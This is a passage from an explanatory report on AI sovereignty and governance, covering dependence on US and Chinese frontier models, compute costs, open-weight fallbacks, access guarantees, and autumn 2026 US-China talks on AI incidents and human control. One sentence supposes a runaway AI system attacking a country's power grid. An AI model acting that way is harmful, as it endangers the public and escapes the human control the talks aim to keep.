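Most governments have to worry about their supply of AI as well as its dangers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States and China. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

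This fear complicates any safety agreement. A rule that let only a few approved countries develop frontier models might reduce the risk of an attack, but it would leave all other countries dependent on those few for help with tax records, medical research and software. A small country could reasonably support limits on AI weapons and still vote against such a rule.

An ally's promise of access may not be enough to stop a state from building its own system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived its system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

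Frontier AI is harder to duplicate. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs at least 130 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should give up on training frontier models and instead secure the ability to run existing ones. They estimate that computers for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

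A country can fall back on open-weight models, but it also needs the machines to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. China could stop releasing its best models, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of open-weight models and practise switching to them.

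They also want formal guarantees from the countries that produce frontier models, including published criteria for cutting off access, advance consultation, and exceptions for allies. Such guarantees could make a wider agreement more attractive. Belfield proposes offering advanced chips to countries that accept inspections, much as nuclear exporters offered civilian technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

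Forethought's proposal would give countries that stop training frontier models cheap but restricted access to the joint project's AI and a share of 10% of its equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country took part, India would get about 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. This threat might work, but it relies on the same kind of dependence that drove Europe to build Galileo.

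### The United States and China in autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that can produce frontier models, had more direct talks in the autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is relatively easy to accept because neither side has to give up a capability or admit an inspector. It could still prevent a war if a runaway AI system attacked one country's power grid and that country had to decide quickly whether the other government had ordered the attack.

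Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing.

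The reported terms cover how people behave, not what either country may train, sell or give to its armed forces. This avoids having to separate military models from civilian ones, but it makes the promise almost impossible to check. An officer who approved a model's targets every few seconds without reading them would still be involved in the decision.
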